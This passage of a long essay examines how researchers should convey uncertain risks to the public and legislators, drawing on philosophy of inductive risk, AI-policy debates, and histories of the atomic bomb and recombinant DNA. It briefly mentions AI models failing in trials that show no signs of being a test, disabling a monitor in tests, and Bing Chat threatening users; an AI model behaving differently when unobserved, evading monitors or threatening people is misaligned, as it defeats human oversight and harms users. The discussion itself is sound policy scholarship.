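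Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 10%, he argued, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, so she still has to decide whether her evidence is good enough. Douglas agrees that estimating uncertainty only moves the value judgement back a level, where it is harder to see. Jeffrey did briefly address this problem, although Douglas writes that, to her knowledge, none of Rudner's critics had. He answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he conceded that this was a weighty difficulty for his view. He also admitted that his account looked little like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations without assigning them a probability.

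The counter-reply is correct, but it matters less in practice than it might seem. Ruth could say that the model failed in 8% of the trials that showed no signs of being a test, and that the true rate is probably between 2% and 19%. She would still be judging how wide to make that range and which events to count. But she would leave the much larger judgement, whether such a failure rate is tolerable, to the people who will live with it.

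She could hedge further by stating her assumptions or giving several interpretations of the doubtful trials. With enough hedges her claim becomes almost certain but less useful. A legislator who hears that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 60% has learned very little. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging where the plain claim depends on standards that people do not widely share. That defense applies to estimates of extinction risk, because researchers disagree about what would count as evidence, but a count of failed trials needs fewer hedges.

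Advisers also can't always choose how to express their results. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of how they must communicate. For example, a researcher might have to mark a risk as above or below 5% on a government form. If her estimate is "around 5%", she still has to tick one box, and it makes sense for her to consider which mistake would be worse.

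The value-free ideal is the view that social and ethical values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. Most specialists reject it, though the philosopher Matthew Brown notes that the question is not completely settled. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, discusses a milder version, that scientists should avoid such value judgements as much as possible. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, revives the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois's argument that scientists in a democracy should keep their values out of their findings so that citizens can trust and use them. The two sides may be closer than they sound. Fagan, in a review of Douglas's 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, points out that better evidence leaves less uncertainty for scientists to manage with value judgements, so Douglas's arguments could equally support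 keeping the role of values small.

Scholars still disagree about how scientists should describe weak evidence. In her book, Douglas imagines an air pollutant that is correlated with deaths from respiratory disease, though nobody has shown that it causes them. If controlling the pollutant is cheap, she thinks a scientist could responsibly suggest that there is enough evidence to say it contributes to those deaths. In *The Myth of Objective Scientists* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011), the policy scholar Roger Pielke objects that this lets the scientist's opinion of a policy determine how she describes the evidence. He asks what she should do if the controls are expensive and some people lose out.

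Pielke has the stronger argument in this exchange. The scientist could say, "Nobody has shown that the pollutant causes these deaths, but controlling it is cheap, so I would do it." This gives the legislator the same reason to act, and lets her disagree about the cost without disputing the science.

### A threshold for warning

The same separation helps with warnings. A researcher should base the stated probability of a danger on the evidence. When deciding whether that probability is high enough to justify a warning, the researcher should also consider the consequences of a mistake.

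A simple formula illustrates how. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will come if nobody acts, *M* the loss if it comes, and *h* the chance that a warning averts it. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which is a warning of a harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. The expected benefit of warning is *p* × *h* × *M*, because the warning helps only if the danger is real and people manage to avert it. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. The researcher should warn if the benefit is greater:

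*phM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *hM*) > *F*, so she should warn if:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *hM*)

Suppose the harm would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so that *F* = 1 and *M* = 100. If a warning is certain to work, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it has a one in five chance of working, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. With these illustrative numbers, a researcher may have good reason to warn of something she doesn't expect to happen. If she warned of twenty separate dangers, each with a probability of 5%, about nineteen of the warnings would be false alarms, but that alone wouldn't show that she had been wrong to give them.

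The formula leaves out several things, including lost credibility. If a false alarm makes people half as likely to act effectively on the next warning, *h* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the threshold for that warning rises to about 9%. The researcher could include this loss in *F*, but much of it would fall on colleagues who had no say in her decision.

Panic can also do harm, even if the danger is real. People might abandon useful medical software along with the dangerous systems, or a government that heard how powerful AI could become might race to build it first. If a warning made the harm more likely overall, *h* would be negative and no probability would justify giving the warning. The downsides also depend on whom she tells. An email to a manager causes no panic, so it needs far less evidence than a press conference.

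The most serious problem is that people disagree about *M*. If someone thinks the harm is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at *h* = 0.2 is 33%. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might set *M* at a billion, which lowers the threshold to one in 200 million. Nobody can tell whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is above or below a number that small, so almost any frightening story would create a duty to warn. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, where the prize is so large that a tiny probability of God's existence is enough to justify faith. With stakes like these, a researcher who warns of extinction should explain why she thinks it could happen, rather than rely on the formula and the size of the loss.

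### Honesty and effectiveness

A researcher who warns the public may lose some of her audience with every caveat. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said scientists must tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but they also want to prevent disasters. That requires public support and therefore media coverage, and the media reward scary scenarios and simple statements. He called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

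Critics often left out that last sentence and presented the rest as an admission that climate scientists exaggerate. Schneider later explained that he had been describing the pressure of very short interviews, not recommending exaggeration. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with longer articles and books that contain the caveats. For example, an AI researcher could say that people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. This is good advice as long as the short statement is true by itself, because most people who hear it will never read the book. A useful test is whether someone who did read the book would feel misled by the interview.

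The philosopher Stephen John takes a more radical position in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), arguing that scientists have no general duty to be transparent, open or even sincere. Because many people have a false picture of how science works, ordinary scientific practice can look like misconduct to them, and openness can make them distrust reliable claims. One of his examples is the 2009 release of hacked emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics took the scientists' informal remarks as proof of fraud, though later inquiries found none. Ruth's complete records might have a similar effect, since they would contain discarded trials, changed labels and perhaps tasteless jokes.

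One reply to John's argument is that secrets tend to come out, and people then take the concealment as a sign of guilt. Another is that the argument works best when scientists know which claims deserve trust. Climate scientists broadly agreed that humans were warming the planet, but AI researchers disagree about whether their systems might kill everyone. If each of them hid whatever might confuse the public, people would hear several confident but incompatible accounts. Companies would also have an excuse for hiding embarrassing results.

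Removing caveats can also have terrible consequences. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describe the dossier that the British government published in 2002 on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. An official review later found no deliberate distortion but concluded that the dossier had omitted or obscured warnings about the limits of the intelligence. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. Van der Bles and colleagues also tentatively suggest that admitting uncertainty does not necessarily put audiences off, which would further weaken the case for omitting caveats.

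John is right that publishing information is different from informing people. Ruth could release thousands of pages of records and leave her customers more confused. But she can solve this by explaining why she discarded some trials and what difference they would have made, so the risk of confusion is a reason to be more open, not less.

### Four ways to advise a legislator

Suppose a legislator asks an AI researcher whether the government should pause development of more powerful models. Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four roles the researcher could take.

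| Role | What the researcher does | How she might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research and leaves its use to others | She sends her papers and offers no view on a pause |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions | She says how often models disabled a monitor in her tests |
| Issue advocate | Argues for a particular option | She says that the government should pause development for a year |
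| Honest broker | Sets out the range of options without pressing for one | She compares a pause, compulsory testing and no new rules |

Pielke thinks an expert's right role depends on the situation. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so an expert only has to say where it is heading. When people disagree about values or the science is very uncertain, facts won't settle the matter, and Pielke recommends open advocacy or honest brokering. People disagree about values and the science is very uncertain in the case of a pause in AI development, so a legislator needs more than a researcher's test results to decide what to do.

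Pielke particularly criticises scientists who disguise advocacy as science. A researcher does this if she says "the science" requires a pause when her conclusion also depends on how much she values economic growth. So does an opponent who says a pause has no scientific basis when he mainly dislikes regulation.

Some philosophers object that even an honest broker makes value judgements, because she has to choose which facts to present. If she describes the models' failures but not the medical research that a pause might delay, every statement could be true and the legislator would still lean towards a pause. Choosing which options to list also involves a value judgement, since a one-year pause looks moderate beside a permanent ban and drastic beside a voluntary code. A science arbiter can't avoid value judgements either, because if the legislator asks whether a pause would make people safer,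 someone has to decide which people and which dangers to consider.

None of the roles is free of values, but an honest broker can still give a much fairer picture than an advocate. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) recommends that advisers state values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and develop several policy packages to suit different goals. The researcher might say that if the legislator's priority is to avoid losing control of AI, a pause would allow more time for testing, provided that other countries joined. If the priority is to stay ahead of China, a pause that China did not join would work against that goal, and compulsory testing might be a better compromise. The legislator can then see how her values affect the answer. A group of advisers with different priorities would probably do this better than one person, because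 each would notice what the others had left out.

The researcher can also explain what she would test during a pause and how long it would take, but she can't say whether China would cooperate. If the legislator asks what she would do, she should not pretend to have no opinion. She could answer, "I'd pause, because I care more about a small chance of disaster than about getting new products a year earlier." This is advocacy, but it makes clear that her recommendation depends on her values as well as her evidence. Pielke's review allows scientists to advocate a policy even on weak evidence, as long as they say they are doing this.

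### Whether to wait for better evidence

The legislator might reply that she will act only when there is solid evidence of danger. Such a high standard of proof is not neutral, because it resolves the "evidence dilemma" of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in favour of waiting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such standards can lead governments to neglect serious risks and make evidence harder to get.

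They are responding to several calls for caution. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he said regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them.

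According to Casper and colleagues, the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and some give no warning. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch. Companies also have reasons not to look for problems, and lawyers commonly advise their engineers not to put hazards in writing, because the documents might appear in court. If governments refuse to act without evidence, they give companies another reason not to collect it.

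Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for proof as a delaying tactic. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also criticise Bommasani's group for not disclosing in its article that five members had ties to companies. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't show that the group's argument is wrong.

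Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report serious incidents or pay for independent risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation now, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

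The threshold formula supports part of this argument if *F* is the cost of a rule against a danger that turns out not to exist. With *M* = 100 and *h* = 0.2, a pause with a cost of 20 would be justified only if the probability of harm were at least 50%. For a registration rule with a cost of 0.1, the threshold would be only 0.5%. However, a registration rule is worth having only if somebody uses the information it produces, and it is less likely than a pause to prevent a disaster. If its chance of preventing one were 2% instead of 20%, the threshold would rise to about 4.8%.

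The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that a high standard of evidence for drastic measures is a safeguard. Without it, governments may adopt rules that entrench large companies, delay useful products and stay in force long after people discover they were mistakes. If a plausible scenario were enough to justify restrictions, a government would have no good way to choose among the many plausible scenarios. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry's allies were denying it. There is much less evidence that humans will lose control of AI, so someone can ask for more in good faith.

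The two sides also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group wanted a high standard only for highly committal policies. It also supported registration and incident reporting, but did not say what role regulators should have. Casper and colleagues want governments to make such measures compulsory, and they have the better case on this point, because a company that has found something alarming has the most reason not to disclose it voluntarily.

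But their argument gives little support to a pause, which is a substantive regulation. A researcher could tell the legislator that the evidence doesn't settle whether to pause, and advise her to require companies to produce better evidence first. That advice is sensible if dangerous systems are likely to cause smaller accidents before a catastrophe. But if the first clear evidence of a loss of control could be the catastrophe itself, incident reports would come too late, and the legislator would have to decide about a pause on much weaker evidence than she would like.

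## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1957

Between 1939 and 1957, physicists who understood the atomic bomb had to decide several times whom to tell about it. They approached rival laboratories, a president, one another and eventually the public worldwide. Many of their letters and reports survive, so we can see what they knew when they made each choice.

### Szilard's plan for secrecy

In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His colleagues thought the chain reaction he feared was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. But in January 1939 he learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, the reaction could spread fast enough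 to cause an enormous explosion.

Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. By Szilard's later account, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that both Fermi and Szilard wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. This was a dispute about inductive risk, since they could have agreed on the 10% estimate and still disagreed about what to do.

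In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments, and said he would cable if the Americans decided to withhold their results. Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter to Joliot from Fermi did not mention secrecy. The French team then published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

German troops invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia that same month, and Szilard and his friends worked out a plan that gave scientists less reason to refuse. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and two prominent British physicists promised support.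 In early April Joliot cabled that he would publish anyway.

His reasons were better than they look in hindsight. He believed in open science, and he thought bombs were many years away. He doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought the secret was already out, because an American news release had wrongly equated a different finding with his. Weart suggests he might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to him.

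On 22 April the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate that each uranium nucleus released between three and four neutrons when it split. The true average is about 2.5. Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research.

Szilard's idea of secrecy began to work only in 1940, when his colleagues felt they were practically at war as Hitler's armies overran France. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded him not to publish. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to vet American papers on fission, without government involvement.

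### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard had meanwhile turned to the American government and had Einstein, a more famous scientist, sign the warning. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now seemed almost certain in the immediate future. He called it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. A single bomb might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Einstein indicated how confident he was in each claim, so Roosevelt could see which parts were speculative.

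Einstein also used the letter to recommend a permanent link between the administration and the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and money to speed up the experiments. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines. The letter clearly implied that America should get the bomb before Germany did.

According to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, the economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter that October. It is usually credited with launching what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein disputes this in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). Roosevelt's immediate response was to set up a small committee to coordinate research, and by about 1941 the Americans thought bombs were probably too difficult to be worth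 the effort. British scientists disagreed and convinced Vannevar Bush, a science administrator with the power to start a full programme. Wellerstein doubts that the timeline would have been much different without Einstein's letter, though he admits this is speculative.

He seems to be right about the timing, because the programme accelerated only two years later, in response to a different document. He gives Szilard more credit for the secrecy campaign, which made physicists think about security and grew by stages into the Manhattan Project's system of military secrecy, with which Szilard himself later came into conflict.

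The letter still shows how a warning can increase the danger it describes. American scientists said they were building a bomb mainly because they feared a German one, but Germany never came close to having one. The fear was reasonable in 1939, given what a Nazi monopoly would have meant, but the programme it inspired continued after the German threat had gone.

### Rotblat's silent departure

Byers (2002) writes that many Manhattan Project scientists came to fear a post-war arms race more than a German bomb. In 1944 Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control of atomic energy, but they rejected the idea.

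Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, left at the end of 1944. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he explained that the enormous American effort had convinced him that Germany could not be doing the same. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

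His departure did not serve as a warning to his colleagues or the public. According to Pugwash History (2009), security officials had a thick file accusing him of being a spy, and he was not free to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The public did not know the project existed.

Rotblat is often called the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds, but his motives are hard to check. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, writes that the story did not become public until Rotblat's 1985 article, and thinks it is more complicated than the usual version. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with his account. The date of his departure is well established, but the account of what Groves said over dinner rests largely on Rotblat's memory four decades later.

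### Two answers in June 1945

According to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico, the Interim Committee, a group advising on atomic policy, concluded on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When this news reached the project's laboratory in Chicago, seven scientists, including Szilard, wrote a reply, with the physicist James Franck as chair.

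Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, disclaimed any authority on national or international policy. But they felt a duty to speak because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that other countries already understood the basic physics, so America could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. Safety would therefore depend on an international agreement, which would require trust. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted to abolish such weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. America might then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

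For readers who thought international control was hopeless, they also argued that if an arms race was inevitable, revealing the bomb would start it, so America should keep it hidden for longer and extend its lead.

Five days later the Interim Committee's scientific advisers gave the opposite advice. The panel included Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Its two-page memorandum, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), reported that their colleagues were "not unanimous". Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others stressed the American lives that immediate use could save. The panel could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

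Both groups made partly political judgements while denying any special competence in politics. The panel recommended a course of action that depended on how Japan's leaders would react, then said that scientists had no claim to such competence. Its technical judgement was also weaker than it sounds, because it had no worked-out plan to reject. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, points out that the project had put no technical effort into using the bomb to end the war without bloodshed. Even a well-engineered demonstration might have failed, for example if Japan's military leaders had dismissed it as a trick.

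The panel said that America should first tell Russia, France and China about its progress and ask how they could cooperate. The government took the part of the panel's advice that matched its plans, but in July President Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

Historians credit the Franck committee with foreseeing the arms race. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee was less accurate about how soon the bomb would become so powerful. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years, but the first one tested, five weeks after its report, was about that powerful. It is much more doubtful that a demonstration would have prevented the race, because Soviet spies had already penetrated the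 project and Stalin had his own programme.

### The poll and the petition

In July, Arthur Compton, the panel member responsible for the Chicago laboratory, asked for a poll of its scientists. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective at bringing a prompt surrender at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
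| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

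The results could be used to claim that a large majority accepted military use, since the first three options add up to 87%, or that a large majority wanted a demonstration first, since the middle three add up to 83%. The writer JF Ptak, quoted in Gizmodo, observes that the results seemed to suit whoever was interpreting them.

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous. It could mean bombing an empty stretch of coast, a naval base or a city. Some of the 69 who chose it may have thought that Hiroshima qualified, though Japan then had only three days to surrender before the second bomb. The sample was also imperfect, because section chiefs chose which members of their groups saw the questions and about a third of the eligible academic staff did not vote. Daniels polled only Chicago, so his figures don't measure opinion at Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling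 the bomb.

Szilard was trying to reach the president by another route. He first asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and got 59 signatures (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*). To broaden his support, he wrote a milder version, dated 17 July, which got 70 signatures (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). In it he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider the moral responsibilities before deciding.

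Almost nobody outside the project could join this argument. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard told his colleagues that the public's ignorance "increases our responsibility". He wrote that they were a sample of the population, and the only part of it in a position to form an opinion. This is a strong reason for the scientists to speak, but a weaker reason to treat them as the public's representatives, because Chicago physicists were an unrepresentative sample of Americans and few of them had sons waiting to invade Japan.

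Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, refused to sign Szilard's petition. He told Szilard that scientists had built the bomb by accident of circumstance, and that this did not entitle them to a say in its use. He said their responsibility was to get the facts to the people, and for that purpose "actual combat-use might even be the best thing". Teller thus used the duty to inform the public to defend dropping the bomb. Szilard thought that people should not have to learn of the danger from the destruction of a city. Decades later Teller said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of supporting the petition and that he was ashamed of it.

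According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), military authorities at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Groves insisted that Szilard use official channels, so Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as "Secret", and Truman never saw it.

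Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that they wanted the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. There is little reason to think the petition would have changed Truman's mind, but its failure doesn't show that he weighed the scientists' warning and rejected it, because Groves controlled the petition's route to him.

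### Going public

The public learned of the bomb on 6 August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. A year later, only about 2% of Americans had not heard of it, according to surveys described in a 1940s article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has republished (Eberhart, 2020). Scientists who had worked in secret were suddenly in demand as speakers and witnesses.

The physicists' first political fight was over who would run atomic energy in America. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run the programme and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose it, lobbied Congress and briefed journalists. The associations joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, all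 members of the June panel, initially supported the bill.

The opponents won when the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. Historians generally give the scientists some of the credit, but how much they deserve is uncertain because they had powerful allies, including Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act. The victory was narrower than the scientists had hoped, since the Act kept strict secrecy and the commission went on to produce thousands of warheads. The United Nations never agreed on international control, which mattered more to Franck and Szilard. Wellerstein told Grace that even military men had thought international control reasonable until relations with the Soviet Union soured.

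The hydrogen bomb prompted a much broader warning. On 9 July 1955 Bertrand Russell released a manifesto in London that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The eleven signatories also included Joliot, who had refused in 1939 to keep his research on neutrons secret, and Rotblat. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, said that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest, and called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

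The manifesto helped to make human extinction a subject for public debate, but no government renounced war because of it. Its clearest practical result was a conference in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. It was the first of a long series. British Pugwash's *The Life and Work of Prof Joseph Rotblat* credits Rotblat with helping to create the conferences. He and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

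Unlike the manifesto, Pugwash worked mostly through private talks, and many participants could take what they heard back to their governments. Admirers credit these talks with preparing the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. It is hard to tell how much the talks contributed, because some participants also advised governments directly and official negotiators were discussing the same questions. Critics in the United States suspected that the Soviet delegates were there to spread propaganda.

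### How far the comparison with AI goes

Wartime secrecy makes the events of 1945 a poor test of whether public warnings work. Szilard could not take his petition to a newspaper without risking prosecution under the Espionage Act. AI researchers can also face consequences for speaking out, but Jacob Coxon could resign and explain why publicly. The scientists of 1945 lobbied most successfully once the bomb was no longer secret.

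The Manhattan Project also had a single client. One president could decide whether to use the bomb, so persuading him would have been enough, but one general could keep a petition from reaching him. AI has several competing developers, customers everywhere and many governments with some power over it. A warning about AI could therefore not be kept from all of them by one official, but nobody who received it could act for everyone. This makes AI more like fission research in the spring of 1939, when several laboratories were racing to publish and Szilard's plan to withhold results failed because one of them would not join.

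The most important difference is that by the end of July 1945 nobody who had seen the test results doubted that the bomb worked. The scientists disagreed about diplomacy, morality and the Japanese government, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the worst danger is real, as Fermi and Szilard did in January 1939. Within two months, experiments showed that uranium released the neutrons needed for a chain reaction, and in December 1942 a team led by Fermi started a working reactor. AI researchers have no comparable measurement to show whether people will lose control of future systems.

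## Recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and climate change

In 1973 molecular biologists were in a position closer to that of AI researchers today. They had learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared it might create a new disease, but nobody had evidence that it had. The chemists who worried about the ozone layer and the climatologists who worried about carbon dioxide also began with theories, but preventing the harm they feared meant changing whole industries.

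### Recombinant DNA

Biologists mostly used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. If a researcher gave it genes from a tumour virus and it escaped from the laboratory, it might conceivably spread cancer. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed an experiment with a monkey virus after colleagues objected. In June 1973, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to splice genes. A majority voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and a smaller majority voted to publish the request. The chairs of the meeting, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, signed the letter, which *Science* printed that September.

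The Academy turned to Berg, who met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. They decided to ask researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments they thought most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses, or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the appeal in July. The eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the method. The group acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

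Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg had several advantages over Szilard, who had failed to get that kind of cooperation in 1939. Berg's co-signatories were among the most eminent people in the field, whereas Joliot had believed that only two refugees were behind Szilard's plan. Berg's group also asked for a short delay to some experiments and did not ask anyone to keep results secret. Nor did they have to contend with the fear, present in 1939, that Hitler would build an atomic bomb first.

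The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. The NIH began to relax them within three years, as the feared dangers failed to appear.

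The historian Luis Campos describes the Asilomar meeting as "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), though people often present it as a model of scientists governing themselves. He says that there were Nobel laureates on both sides and that the participants did not start setting guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. Technical discussion dominated, and hardly anyone talked about the people the technology might affect.

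The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Journalists could attend only if they published nothing until the meeting was over. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers could reply that four days were barely enough to discuss laboratory safety, and that a wider agenda might have produced no agreement. That is a good defence of a narrow first meeting, but it doesn't justify letting the same people make every later decision. They were experts on how bacteria behave, but they also wanted to do the experiments, and people living near their laboratories had not agreed to take any risk.

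### The Cambridge hearings

Some of those neighbours soon got a say. Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and a university committee had judged it safe. After a local newspaper reported on the plan, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), he had been comparing the research to Frankenstein and told the hearing that this was his way of describing what happens "when genes are put together in a new way". In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, did not understand its abbreviations.

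Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist, defended the research in front of the councillors, while his colleague George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed it. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a citizens' board to study the question.

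Some people wanted the board to consist of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this idea in a letter to the council because he expected it to produce antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead appointed eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist. They questioned scientists from both sides for months while the council extended the moratorium. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. The council adopted the recommendations the following month after rejecting Vellucci's proposal for a total ban. The vote was unanimous, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even the mayor voted for the ordinance.

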